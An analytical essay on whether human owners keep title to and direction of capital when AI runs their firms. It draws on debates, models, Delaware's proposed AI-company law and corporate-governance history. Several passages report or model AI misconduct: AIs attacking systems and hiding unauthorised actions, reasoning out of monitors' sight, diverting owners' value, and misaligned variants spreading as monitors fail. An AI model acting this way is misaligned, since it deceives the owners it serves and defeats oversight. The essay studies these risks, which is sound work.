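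The assumption can fail in several ways. Faithful AI may be harder to build than the other kind, which is the problem team B faces. People may also care about things other than influence, and so invest less. If AIs with their own goals hold 1 percent of all wealth and invest all of it, while people invest only a tenth of theirs, the AIs have about 9 percent of what is invested. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which is right if people set aside a fixed part of their wealth and leave it to grow. If they keep spending from it, they lose share to the AIs every year. Christiano also worries that people will hand their resources to an unfaithful AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". Clara makes this mistake, which has nothing to do with how well a faithful AI would have performed for her.

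The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a deeper problem in reply to Christiano. An AI can respect its owner's wishes as they stand, mistakes included, or it can work out what would serve the owner best and do that. The first kind stays under control but does worse, especially against rivals that exploit human mistakes. The second kind competes well, but the owner has to trust its judgement about what the owner wants. Some strategies are also too complicated for a person to understand, so no one could knowingly choose to copy them. If Ruth insists on understanding every large decision before she approves it, she gives up those strategies.

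Christiano answered that the AI's instruction would be something like making its owner rich while keeping the company and its earnings under the owner's control, rather than "start a car company, I hear those are profitable". An AI could carry out that instruction in ways the owner never understands. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier case for the safety of such systems had relied on far narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday, and that his argument switched between narrow and broad wishes. Christiano replied that the relevant wishes had always been those a person would have on reflection.

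That exchange matters for premise 3 because strategy-stealing preserves direction by giving up review. An owner who gives the broad order and leaves the rest to her AI keeps pace with Clara because she has adopted Clara's arrangement, and she differs from Clara only if her AI is faithful. If Wei Dai is right about the tension, keeping the final say will remain some competitive disadvantage even with excellent AI, and premise 3 will hold in a weaker form. Premise 5 would then address whether direction also survives.

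### Whom the delegate serves

*Gradual Disempowerment* treats the handing of decisions to AI as a loss for people. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks it could be a very good thing if the AI is aligned, which is the researchers' word for an AI that tries to do what people want. People are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and keeping them in charge might one day look like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. Aligned AI could even increase their effective control, because more of what they want would happen. This fits the distinction between direction and personal decision-making. Davidson also doesn't see why competition would strip owners of their capital. An owner can compete by letting an AI make as much money as possible with no oversight at all, and still own the money. (How income would divide between people and AI is a separate question.)

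Davidson expects many people to lose influence, but not everyone, because only dozens of people run the few dominant states and AI companies, and a truthful AI would warn them if they were about to lose control. They could then agree to hold back. Davidson thinks this is probably an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same parties repeatedly face the same temptation to cheat, so cheats can expect to suffer for it later.

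Suppose two powers agree to keep people in charge. In this invented example, each gains 3 a year if both do so and 1 if neither does. If only one drops human control, it gains 5 that year and the other gets nothing, but the other then follows, and each gains 1 in every later year. Keeping the agreement is better for a power as long as it values a gain next year at least half as much as the same gain this year. But this holds only if each can see what the other is doing and can still punish cheating later, which it can't if a year's head start settles the contest for good.

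Even if the few do coordinate, the result depends on whether owners are counted by wealth or by number. The argument concludes that owners who direct their capital will hold a minority of the wealth. That would be false if a few dozen people held most of the world's capital and still directed it, even though nearly everyone else would have lost their say. Davidson calls this outcome power concentration and finds it far more plausible than a world in which nobody directs anything. Davidson guesses that such a world, with aligned AI, is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

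Davidson also tries to build the best case for the other side and finds it more convincing than expected. It assumes AI that isn't trying to seize power but isn't faithful either. About twenty leading companies compete, along with several blocs of countries. To keep up, an owner has to use AI that diverts more than 99 percent of the value to its own ends and gives her the rest. People adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable, and companies stop offering AI that tells them otherwise. Governments can't agree to stop, because one country's AI can't verify another's without inspecting its code and training data, and no country will open these to an unverified foreign AI. In this scenario the loss is mostly leakage, so premise 1 fails along with direction. Davidson doubts that it would last, since millions of AI researchers working at more than a hundred times human speed would either fix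 a half-aligned system or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

Kulveit, first author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, responded in the discussion that followed. Kulveit thinks people could lose influence even if all AI were aligned in the ordinary sense, where an AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. This is because the AI in a large institution will serve the institution. A government's AI might be aligned to the state in general, and then officials would end up rubber-stamping its decisions and no particular person would have real power. Or it might be aligned to one person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist that. Kulveit also rejects the idea of dozens of people controlling states and companies, because the person nominally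 in charge is often more like a servant of the organisation, as the British king is a servant of the state that acts in his name.

Davidson replied by asking why the people at the top wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. This reply is strong for a private firm with one owner, such as Clara's, because she can tell her AI whom to serve and no separate institution can dispute it. It is weaker for a company with a million shareholders, where no single person's wishes settle what the firm should do and an AI aligned to "the company" may be the only kind everyone will accept.

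A common proposal is to give every person their own AI representative. This would help small shareholders vote and complain, but companies and states would have representatives too, and could afford better ones. Today a citizen who sues a corporation faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are still people, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. Nothing similar limits the gap between a cheap AI and one running on a corporation's full budget. A corporation's AIs can also share plans freely, while personal AIs serve people who want different things. People may therefore end up with less control than they have now, even if their representatives serve them faithfully. This is uncertain because it depends on how bargaining turns out between AIs of unequal strength.

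Kulveit's most awkward point for the whole discussion is that culture shapes what people want. This answers Davidson, who expects people to keep control of culture as long as they have the money, because producers have to give them what they want. Kulveit gives the example of anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money, that influence Elon Musk's opinions. Suppose Clara's AI spends ten years persuading her to want exactly what it was going to do anyway. If she had wanted something else, it would have done that, so by the definition of direction she directs her firm, but few people would find this reassuring. Davidson replies that people will own the AIs that produce the culture, which helps only if they direct those AIs.

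### When to hand over everything

Decision theory shows more exactly what an owner must believe for full delegation to make sense. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) start with an AI that shares its principal's values and differs only in its beliefs. In their example, the principal thinks two states of the world, *a* and *b*, are equally likely. She must bet on one, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong, so on her own she expects 0. She knows that the AI puts the probability of *a* at 80 percent when *a* is true and 10 percent when *b* is true. The AI therefore always bets on the right state, and delegating gets her 1.

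To prefer delegation on every possible problem, rather than on just one, she needs what the paper calls total trust. Whenever she learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must also expect it to be at least *t*. If the AI's values may also differ from hers, the condition is stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, once she has learned what the AI believes and wants, she must never prefer one action to another unless the AI does too. In practice, this requires near-perfect alignment.

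Full delegation is close to this case, since Clara's AI decides everything. But the theorem doesn't show that Clara is irrational. She only needs to do better on average over the problems her firm will actually meet, and an AI with more options may lead the firm to better problems. Herrmann and colleagues show that such delegation can be worthwhile even when the AI's values are some way from the owner's. If Clara's AI earned 10 percent and spent a fifth of that on aims she doesn't share, she would still get 8 percent, against Ruth's 5. This is a problem for defenders of faithful delegation, because even without competition, a sensible owner who cares about money has a reason to accept an unfaithful delegate.

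The same paper contains an example that favours keeping the final say, though the paper uses it for another purpose. The principal thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain. The AI will forecast either 60 or 40 percent, and she knows it is underconfident, because it always rains when the AI says 60 and never when it says 40. Suppose they are offered a ticket that costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. Deciding alone, she would turn it down, and so would the AI, even when its forecast is 60 percent. But if she hears the forecast and then decides for herself, she buys the ticket whenever the AI says 60 percent and makes 10 cents each time. Ruth would do best to work this way whenever she knows something about her AI's errors that the AI doesn't, as long as she gains more than she loses by listening to it.

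Ruth could also divide the decisions instead of reviewing them all. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) models a firm in which a human or AI strategist announces a few choices that guide everyone else's. Gans assumes that AI is better where data is plentiful and worse where the decision calls for judgement. The more people believe a strategist, the less formal control it needs to get its way. So an AI needs the least formal authority where its analysis is best, because people will follow it anyway. Gans recommends giving the AI different levels of authority for different types of decision, and extending them as it proves itself. Ruth might leave routes and fuel to her AI and decide for herself which businesses to be in. She would then have less to review, but real authority would also move to the AI wherever she simply believed it, as in Aghion and Tirole's model of the overloaded boss.

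Control can also pass between a person and an AI during a project. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies a project that either a person directs with AI help or an AI runs alone. Errors come in clusters because the AI builds on its own mistakes. In records of real coding agents, models that took account of recent errors predicted later ones better than models that ignored them. The researchers then simulated a project and trained a policy to decide when to switch control, using a score that combines the quality of the work, the costs and the risk. When the AI started in control, the policy scored −93.6, against −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When the person started in control, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for keeping the person in charge throughout.

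Mixed control therefore beat both extremes, but the mix was very sensitive to cost. When Yan and colleagues raised the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level, the time that people spent in charge fell from 76 percent to 14 percent in runs that began under AI control. Stronger clustering of errors had the opposite effect, raising people's time in charge from 0.9 percent at half the normal clustering to 74 percent at one and a half times the normal clustering. The simulation was built on the assumption that human checking reduces errors, so it isn't evidence that checking does. It does show that, even without competition, a modest recurring cost could leave people in charge for only a small part of the time. The best policy also takes control back after a run of errors, which counts against premise 4, the claim that few owners take control back.

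### Checking the AI of late 2026

How faithful AI is and how hard it is to check are partly questions of fact, and recent evidence favours the pessimists on both. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the work of a team at Anthropic that studies what happens inside the company's Claude models. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. A delegate that hides what it has done is not faithful, however much it earns. These incidents don't show how often an AI in charge of a firm would behave this way, but they mean that an owner can't share the assumption, made by the critic of the production web, that it will be faithful.

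Lindsey also reports that checking may be getting harder. The easiest way to supervise a model is to read its answers and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Anthropic team has therefore shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to methods that could help within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

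If each new generation of AI needs new methods of checking, the cost of review looks more like a yearly expense than a one-off, which supports premise 3. Better monitors could still reduce that cost, and Lindsey gives no estimate of how much growth a business loses by checking. But the same facts also make it more expensive not to check. Clara saves the cost of review but bears the losses from every hidden error and every unauthorised attack that a Friday meeting would have stopped. As long as AI behaves like this, the growth gap could be negative, in which case premise 2 would fail.

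## Whether people would still own the capital: economic theory, history and law

Clara gains from her firm's growth only if the proceeds end up in accounts that belong to her, and Premise 1 assumes that they do. Some writers on AI expect instead that people would enter the AI economy owning everything and then gradually lose their share, without anyone seizing it. This view conflicts with the argument about ownership without direction, because it predicts that the human share of capital will fall. If these writers are right, the human share is a useful measure of human influence after all.

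### How a small leak could add up

The rival view takes as its precedent Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution, then lost its dominance within a century or two. Proponents of this view see several reasons why people could lose their dominance too.

Owners of older kinds of capital can be overtaken when capital changes its form. Factories, mines and railways earned more than farmland and were easier to expand, so an industrialist who began with a small loan could overtake a family with a great estate. The new capital of an AI economy might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet.

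Buying a share of every new firm is hard even now, though an aristocrat could in principle have sold everything to do it. An index fund tracks large existing companies, while much of the growth in a period of upheaval comes from firms too young to be in the index. Some of the best young firms also need so little outside money that their founders keep nearly all the shares.

Owners also capture only part of the value that their capital creates. A feudal landlord could take almost the whole surplus as rent because he knew what a field would yield and his tenants had nowhere else to go, but he didn't know what a mill on the same field would yield. Suppose people own all the computing power and rent it to three independent AI businesses. An hour of it is worth $10 to the first, $6 to the second and $5 to the third. If the owners knew these values, they could charge each business the full amount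 and collect $21. If they charge all three the same price, they can collect at most $15, by charging $5. The AI businesses keep the other $6 and can invest it.

Such losses compound. If people lose 1 percent of all capital in each round of investment, their share halves after 69 rounds, and at 10 percent it halves after about 7. Proponents guess that established owners keep less than half of new value even in today's economy. (They add that investors have little power over the managers of their firms, but that concerns direction more than title.)

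How alarming this is depends on what counts as a round. Leakage comes only out of newly created wealth. If a fraction *λ* of what human-held capital earns leaks, and none of what AI-held capital earns does, then human-held capital grows at (1 − *λ*) times the rate of total capital. Once total capital has grown *G*-fold, the human share is *G*^(−*λ*), so it halves after total capital has doubled 1/*λ* times.

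| Leakage | Rounds to halve the human share, if people lose part of all capital | Doublings to halve it, if they lose part of new wealth only | Years for those doublings at 3 percent growth | Years at 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 | 100 | 2,345 | 264 |
| 10 percent | 7 | 10 | 235 | 26 |
| 50 percent | 1 | 2 | 47 | 5 |

A 1 percent leak from new wealth is therefore harmless over any period worth planning for. A 10 percent leak is serious if the economy grows very fast, as people who worry about AI usually expect. Wealth can also flow back to people, for example through taxes. If people lose 10 percent of the new wealth their capital creates but recover half of what AI-held capital earns, their share of capital falls only until the two flows match, at 0.5/(0.1 + 0.5), or 83 percent.

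A more basic difficulty is that the newcomers who overtook the aristocrats were people. Changing forms of capital and imperfect indexing explain how old owners lose out to new ones, but they lower the human share only if the new owners are AIs. In the computing example, people lose the $6 only if no person owns the AI businesses. If Clara owns one, she gets that business's share. So dilution of the human share requires AIs that hold wealth of their own, whether or not the law allows it. The proponents see little economic reason to build such independent agents when obedient ones would be just as useful. They expect independent agents to come from mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy.

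### Whether AIs could save anything

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson gives several reasons to expect the human share to hold. AIs without property rights earn no wages, so all income comes from capital and goes to the people who own it. If AIs did earn wages, competition would push their pay down towards running costs, because it is easy to add computing power and run more copies. That would leave them little to save. If AIs still earned more than that, governments could tax away over half of it. And people wouldn't need to understand the new economy to invest in it, since AIs could invest for them as venture capitalists do today, which would solve much of the indexing problem.

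AIs could still build up wealth if competition pushed their wages towards their running costs. As one critic objected, competition also pushes companies' revenue towards their costs, yet some companies earn slightly more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain lasting advantages of scale. Davidson accepts that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs. Even a small margin would matter. If AIs took over labour's 60 percent of national income and saved 1 percent of their pay, they would save 0.6 percent of national income. In an economy that invests 10 percent of its income, that would be 6 percent of all new wealth. At 30 percent annual growth, losing that much of the new wealth to AIs would halve the human share of wealth in about 44 years.

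Even without wages, an AI that runs a firm could spend the firm's money on things the AI wants and book them as production costs, which a tax office would struggle to detect. Davidson grants that this could tilt the economy towards what AIs prefer, whether or not they are paid. It seems the most likely form of leakage, because it requires no change in the law or in legal ownership.

Another objection was that good advice doesn't help people who are legally barred from investing. At the time of the discussion, in 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since gone public, in November 2026, and the Associated Press put its value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion, so ordinary investors could buy shares only after much of its growth. Another participant replied that such rules exclude AIs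 at least as firmly as people. In that case the gains would go to the people who are legally allowed to invest early. That seems right, and it leaves premise 1 intact, though fewer people would own the capital.

Kulveit's objection about the state is harder to answer. Shares and tax-funded incomes have value only while a state enforces them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, since property already depends entirely on the state. The answer was that a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Anyone who lives on capital alone is in the pensioner's position. Kulveit adds that a state can collect income in someone's name without giving that person much say over it, as HM Revenue and Customs does with the British king.

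### What happened to the landowners

British history supports the claim about new forms of capital. The economist Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland made up more than half of Britain's national wealth around 1700 and makes up less than 2 percent now. A family that had kept all its farmland since then, and bought nothing else, would have seen its share of the country's wealth fall by a factor of at least 25.

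The timing fits less well, because the historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880, a century after the first factories. Many owned land that had coal under it or a town growing on it, and some invested in the new industries. Cheap imported grain hurt the rest by cutting farm rents from the 1870s, and heavier taxes on inherited estates hurt them further from 1894. Landowners also lost their political influence slowly. Parliament repealed the tariffs on imported grain in 1846 against the wishes of most landowners, but the House of Lords kept its power to veto laws until 1911.

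So a century of competition from industrialists wasn't enough to displace the landowners. Politics also helped to displace them, and elsewhere it did so violently. A commenter on Davidson's essay makes the same point about kings, noting that the English executed Charles I and overthrew James II, that the French executed Louis XVI, and that later British kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened. A hostile or captured state may threaten premise 1 more than slow dilution does.

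How much of the old wealth survived is disputed. The writer Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30 percent of England's land, and the heirs of noble families are often said to be very rich. But today's titled families are mainly the ones that kept their wealth. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles, around 2 percent of its population, and far fewer of their descendants live on rents from land today. Far more families kept a comfortable fortune than kept their share of total wealth.

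The analogy fails in two ways, both of which favour people. First, industrialists got good terms because they were scarce and landowners with a suitable site were plentiful. AIs can be copied, so the scarce party would be whoever owns the computing power. Second, aristocrats could not order industrialists to work for them, but owners could order faithful AI to work for them. It would be as if aristocrats with 80 percent of the capital had also had 80 percent of the industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. The analogy is therefore a fair warning only about unfaithful AI.

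### Selection among AIs that keep more for themselves

Even if most AIs handed everything over to their owners, a few that held something back might spread. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models this after first asking what an AI that doesn't care about people would leave them. People and AI divide one unit of resources. The AI gives people a share only because it needs what they supply or because they could hurt it. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people, *γ* the fraction people could cost it if bargaining failed, and *h* the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI will accept a deal that leaves people better off than before only if

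*h* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, *h* is small when AI makes resources more productive for the people who use them. If each unit does ten times as much for people, their share could fall to a tenth of the total without anyone becoming poorer. But if the AI comes to need people for less than a tenth of its output, and they can't otherwise make it worse off, it has no reason to leave them that tenth.

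In the part about selection, AI systems exist in many variants, each growing in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves people a share *a* of its resources, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and then remove a fraction *σ* of its resources. A misaligned variant therefore keeps 1 − *σq* on average, while an aligned one keeps 1 − *a*, so misaligned variants spread whenever *σq* is less than *a*. If aligned variants leave people 10 percent, and monitors catch 80 percent of misaligned variants and take half of what each one has, misaligned variants lose 40 percent on average and die out. If monitors catch only 15 percent, misaligned variants lose 7.5 percent on average and take over.

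The monitors may themselves be AIs from the same population, in which case they get worse at catching cheats as cheating spreads among them. Mohseni shows that this creates a tipping point at a misaligned share of 1 − *a*/(*σq*₀), where *q*₀ is the detection rate when every monitor is aligned. If that rate is 80 percent, the tipping point is 75 percent, and if it is 30 percent, the tipping point falls to 33 percent.

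This is a difficulty for premise 1, because the sanction has to grow with the share of profit that AIs hand over. Under ownership without direction, people collect nearly all the profit. If faithful AIs hand over 90 percent of their profit, AIs that hand over nothing will spread unless they can expect sanctions to take at least 90 percent of theirs.

The result assumes that variants which keep more resources grow faster, and Mohseni says the model doesn't establish this. Today developers and customers decide which AIs get copied, and an AI that kept Clara's profits for itself would give her a reason to buy a different one. Mohseni counts losing a customer as a sanction, along with being retired by the developer, so the model can cover her response. But she would have to notice, and an owner who reviews nothing contributes very little to *q*. The more owners delegate, the more premise 1 depends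 on monitoring by someone else.

Mohseni also assumes that AI's independence and bargaining power rise with its capability, while the harm people can do to it shrinks relative to its output. Property law matters only as a way for people to inflict that harm. On this view, an AI respects people's property rights while continued trade is worth more to it than defecting. After that, the rights have to be enforced, either by another AI, in which case it matters how much that AI cares about people, or by a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. Someone who expects courts and police to keep working normally can reject the bargaining set-up, but must then explain who will run them.

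### What the law allows

In the United States an AI cannot own property, because only people and legal persons such as companies can. The European Parliament suggested a category of "electronic persons" in 2017, but its purpose was to make machines liable for damage. Since companies can own property, the practical question is whether an AI could run a company with no human owner.

*How to Count AIs* notes that Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. The rules for other kinds of company are looser. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise companies governed by software through a "consensus algorithm". The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could even create a limited liability company with no members, by writing an operating agreement that binds the company to follow a program and then resigning as its last member. Many states' laws dissolve a company that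 has no members, and scholars disagree about whether the agreement can override this. If it can, memberless companies would be an exception to premise 1, and the human share would fall as they grew. An AI probably couldn't found one by itself at present. According to Government Technology, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks an AI might raise money or buy companies, but that the "human touches" in the state's rules would stop it from starting one.

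The most detailed proposal for AI-run companies keeps people as owners. In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib describe an "A-corp" that holds property and signs contracts in its own name. Identifiable people would have to own it, and AIs would run it with a digital key that proves their authority. The three expect badly organised A-corps to go bankrupt. They expect the survivors to pursue a coherent set of goals, generally those of the AIs at the top, which won't always match the owner's. An owner who disliked the AI's projects could take out all the money and close the company. But if the company was doing well, she might prefer to let the AI use some of the assets for its own ends, as a kind of salary. This would be leakage with her consent, and the register would still list her as owning everything.

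Delaware is now considering something similar. The idea goes back to House Joint Resolution 7, after which a subcommittee began work on a supervised test of AI agents in corporate governance (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that AI-run commerce will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, unless American law accommodates it. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the plan. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26 to request documents. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on November 19 that the bill had been drafted but not introduced,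 and that it would keep many of the test's records from the public.

The June 2 draft of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) in a 30-month test. Under the draft, an AI agent manages the company and a single member owns it. The member must be a person or a Delaware company, and an AIC without a member has to wind up, so the act would make premise 1 a legal requirement.

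It would also leave the owner plenty of power. She can retrain the AI, withdraw money as long as the company keeps enough capital, and close the company when she likes. She also does not hand over every decision, because the draft defines an AI agent as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals", and the company has to file a statement of its purpose. The owner is generally not liable for the debts of a properly funded AIC, so she risks less by not monitoring it. But she becomes liable if she should have known that the company was departing from its purpose, which gives her a reason to keep checking.

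The rules on death could matter most for premise 4. A person's membership ends when she dies, so the company dissolves and what remains goes to her estate. Clara's daughter would inherit money and would then have to decide whether to hand it to an AI. In the two-type model, that would raise the rate at which delegated capital returns to directing owners. During the test, however, only Delaware companies could apply to own an AIC, so the rules on death would not apply.

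The draft forbids one AIC to be the member of another, which rules out the simplest way to create a company with no person behind it. Its wording still seems to allow an indirect way. An AIC could own an ordinary company that owned a second AIC, which could own another ordinary company that owned the first, so that no human owned any of them. This could happen during the test only if a committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice missed it.

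## The historical record of owners who left decisions to managers and funds

For more than a century, shareholders in large companies have left decisions to hired managers, much as Clara leaves them to AI. This is the closest precedent, though an imperfect one, because managers are people with careers and finances of their own.

### Counting the owners who gave up control

Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance, which held nearly half of all nonfinancial corporate wealth, to find out who in practice had the power to choose each board of directors. Existing managers had that power in 44 percent of the companies, which held 58 percent of the group's wealth. People who owned at least half the shares controlled just 11 percent of the companies and 6 percent of the wealth. Means warned that many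 of these classifications were careful guesses. The count later made Berle and Means's 1932 book famous.

Managers could keep control of a company while owning hardly any of its shares because of how elections worked. A small shareholder could ignore the annual vote, turn up with too few votes to matter, or sign her votes over to a committee the managers had picked. The managers therefore more or less chose their own successors. Shareholders could still revolt, however. In 1929, shareholders of the Childs restaurant chain removed managers who, according to their critics, had tried to turn the customers into vegetarians.

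*Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) collects later counts of manager-controlled companies. In the best known, Robert Larner found that managers controlled 169 of the 200 largest companies in 1963. Larner treated a 10 percent stake as enough for control, while Means had required roughly 20 percent. The lower threshold should have identified more controlling owners, but Larner found far fewer than Means had. But when other researchers lowered the threshold to 5 percent, they found many of the controlling owners missing from Larner's count. Cheffins and Bank also note that only 21 of the companies Berle and Means classified as manager-controlled clearly met the book's own test. They conclude that the separation of ownership and control was common but never complete.

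Elsewhere it was much less common. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998) took the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies and traced control through chains of holding companies to whoever was at the top. Families controlled 30 percent of the companies and governments 18 percent. Among companies worth a little over $500 million, families controlled 45 percent. In at least 69 percent of the large family-controlled companies, a member of the family held a top post.

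In countries whose laws protect small shareholders well, 48 percent of companies had no controlling owner, compared with 27 percent elsewhere. La Porta and colleagues suggest that founders there are more willing to sell because they have less to fear from whoever takes over. If owners treat AI the same way, full delegation will spread slowly as long as they can't trust the AI or recover what it takes, even if delegating earns more.

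The widest survey, *Corporate Control Around the World* (Aminadav and Papaioannou, 2019), covers 26,843 listed companies in 85 countries. Only 9 percent had no shareholder with at least 5 percent of the votes. Clifford Holderness reported in 2009 that 96 percent of a representative sample of US public companies had a shareholder of that size. But a 5 percent holder may be a fund that never interferes. If control requires 20 percent of the votes, companies without a controlling owner made up 58 percent of total market value in the 2019 survey. Market value is the relevant measure for an argument about shares of wealth.

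| Companies | Year | Stake that counts as control | Share with no controlling owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 largest in the US outside finance (Means) | 1929 | About 20 percent | 44 percent |
| 200 largest in the US outside finance (Larner) | 1963 | 10 percent | 85 percent |
| 200 largest US manufacturers (Jean-Marie Chevalier, in Cheffins and Bank) | 1965 | 5 percent | 40 percent |
| 20 largest in each of 27 rich economies (La Porta and colleagues) | 1995 | 20 percent | 36 percent |
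| The same companies | 1995 | 10 percent | 24 percent |
| 26,843 listed companies in 85 countries (Aminadav and Papaioannou) | 2012 | 20 percent | 54 percent |

None of these counts measures direction. A shareholder who only wants profit may get it from managers she had no part in choosing. Larner thought this was mostly what had happened, and that large companies had strayed only slightly from maximising profit. One reviewer, in *Book Reviews*, didn't think the evidence supported that conclusion.

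Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, list ways managers can act against shareholders' interests. They can do business with the company for their own benefit, put in little effort, spend its money on perks, or make it larger and more diversified than shareholders would like. Such expansion could produce a growth gap by itself. If Clara's AI reinvested profits that she would rather have spent, her capital would grow faster because the AI acted against her preferences.

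### What competition favoured

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, try to explain why companies survive when their managers own little of them. They split a decision into four steps. For example, someone proposes buying fifty trucks, someone approves the plan, someone buys the trucks, and someone later checks whether they paid off and sets rewards accordingly. The same people usually propose a plan and carry it out. Fama and Jensen call the other two steps, approving and checking, decision control.

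In a small firm, one or two people know everything that matters, so it is most efficient for them to take all four steps. They should then also own the firm, because outside owners would have little protection against them. But the firm then needs decision-makers who are rich and willing to take risks as well as skilled, and an owner with her whole fortune in one business tends to turn down risky projects that would cut its costs.

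In a large company, knowledge is spread among many people, and the risks are too big for a few owners to bear comfortably. Hired managers then have the advantage, provided that the people who propose and carry out decisions aren't the ones who approve and check them. At the top, the board approves and checks decisions, and it can hire and fire the chief executive. If one manager dominates all of these steps, Fama and Jensen expect the company to suffer in competition.

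The arrangement that spread was different from both Ruth's and Clara's. It is as if Ruth had hired someone else to hold her Friday meetings, so that she no longer reviewed anything herself but her firm's managers still faced a review. If Fama and Jensen are right, much of the cost in premise 3 may come from the owner reviewing in person, and she could avoid that part without giving up the final say. But their only evidence is that such companies exist and last. They don't measure how much faster these companies grew.

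Outsiders also help the owners of listed companies. The share price shows what investors think of the managers' decisions, and a rival who expects to do better can buy up the shares and replace the board. Fama and Jensen call takeovers a "court of last resort". Activist hedge funds use a milder method, buying a small stake and pressing for changes. Alon Brav and colleagues found in 2008 that activists in the United States got at least part of what they wanted in about two-thirds of cases.

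This matters for premise 4 because one attentive investor can take back control of a company that thousands of others have neglected. She will normally appoint new managers rather than decide everything herself, but the company will again have an owner who directs it.

### Heirs, founders and SpaceX

If giving up control made companies much more successful, those with a dominant owner should earn noticeably less. In 1985, Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn studied 511 large American companies and found no significant link between the concentration of ownership and accounting profits. They had expected none, because owners tend to choose the arrangement that suits their business. For the same reason, a simple comparison between owners who delegate to AI and owners who don't would be misleading.

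Family successions come closer to an experiment. When the head of a family firm leaves, the family can keep its shares and appoint either a relative or a professional manager. In a 2006 study of 335 changes of chief executive at listed American companies, Francisco Pérez-González found that companies did worse in both profitability and market value after choosing someone related to the old chief executive, the founder or a large shareholder. But companies that choose a relative may differ in other ways from those that don't.

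In 2007, Morten Bennedsen, Pérez-González and colleagues got round this problem using data on more than 5,000 successions in Denmark. Departing chief executives whose first child was a boy handed over to a relative 39 percent of the time, against 29 percent for those whose first child was a girl. A baby's sex has no other obvious effect on a firm's profits decades later, so they used this difference to estimate that appointing a relative cut the firm's operating return on assets by at least four percentage points. The loss was particularly large in industries that were growing fast or needed highly skilled staff.

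If all of that went into growth, it would be twice the gap between Ruth and Clara. This is good evidence that handing over to someone more capable pays, and that it pays most in the kind of economy people expect from AI. But it gives little support to premise 2, because a family could still dismiss the professional it had hired. The Danish study measures how much a firm loses by having the wrong person run it, not how much it loses when the owner keeps the final say over the right one.

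Founders have a better record than heirs. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach calculated in 2009 that shares in large American companies run by their founders had beaten comparable investments by 8.3 percent a year between 1993 and 2002, or by 4.4 percent after allowing for differences such as industry. Founders who ruined their companies early on were never in that sample, so the figures are weak evidence about the average founder. They do show that some owners kept control without falling behind.

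The most extreme recent example is Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, June 12, 2026. Davis (2026), in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*, quotes the terms of the share sale. Musk can lose the posts of chief executive and chairman only by a majority vote of a special class of shares, most of which he owns. Other shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't remove him. Davis objects that the usual safeguards for investors, such as audits and paying executives in shares, work only if somebody can replace a bad chief executive.

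Nearly all SpaceX shareholders therefore have ownership without direction, yet an owner directs the whole company. This makes it awkward to measure direction by wealth, because the total holdings of directing owners include only Musk's own shares, while the total capital directed by some owner includes all $2.1 trillion. These two totals have long differed. Means describes how the Van Sweringen brothers invested less than $20 million and used a chain of holding companies to control eight railroads with over $2 billion in assets. A fall in the total holdings of directing owners could mean that a few owners have taken control of other people's capital, with no AI involved.

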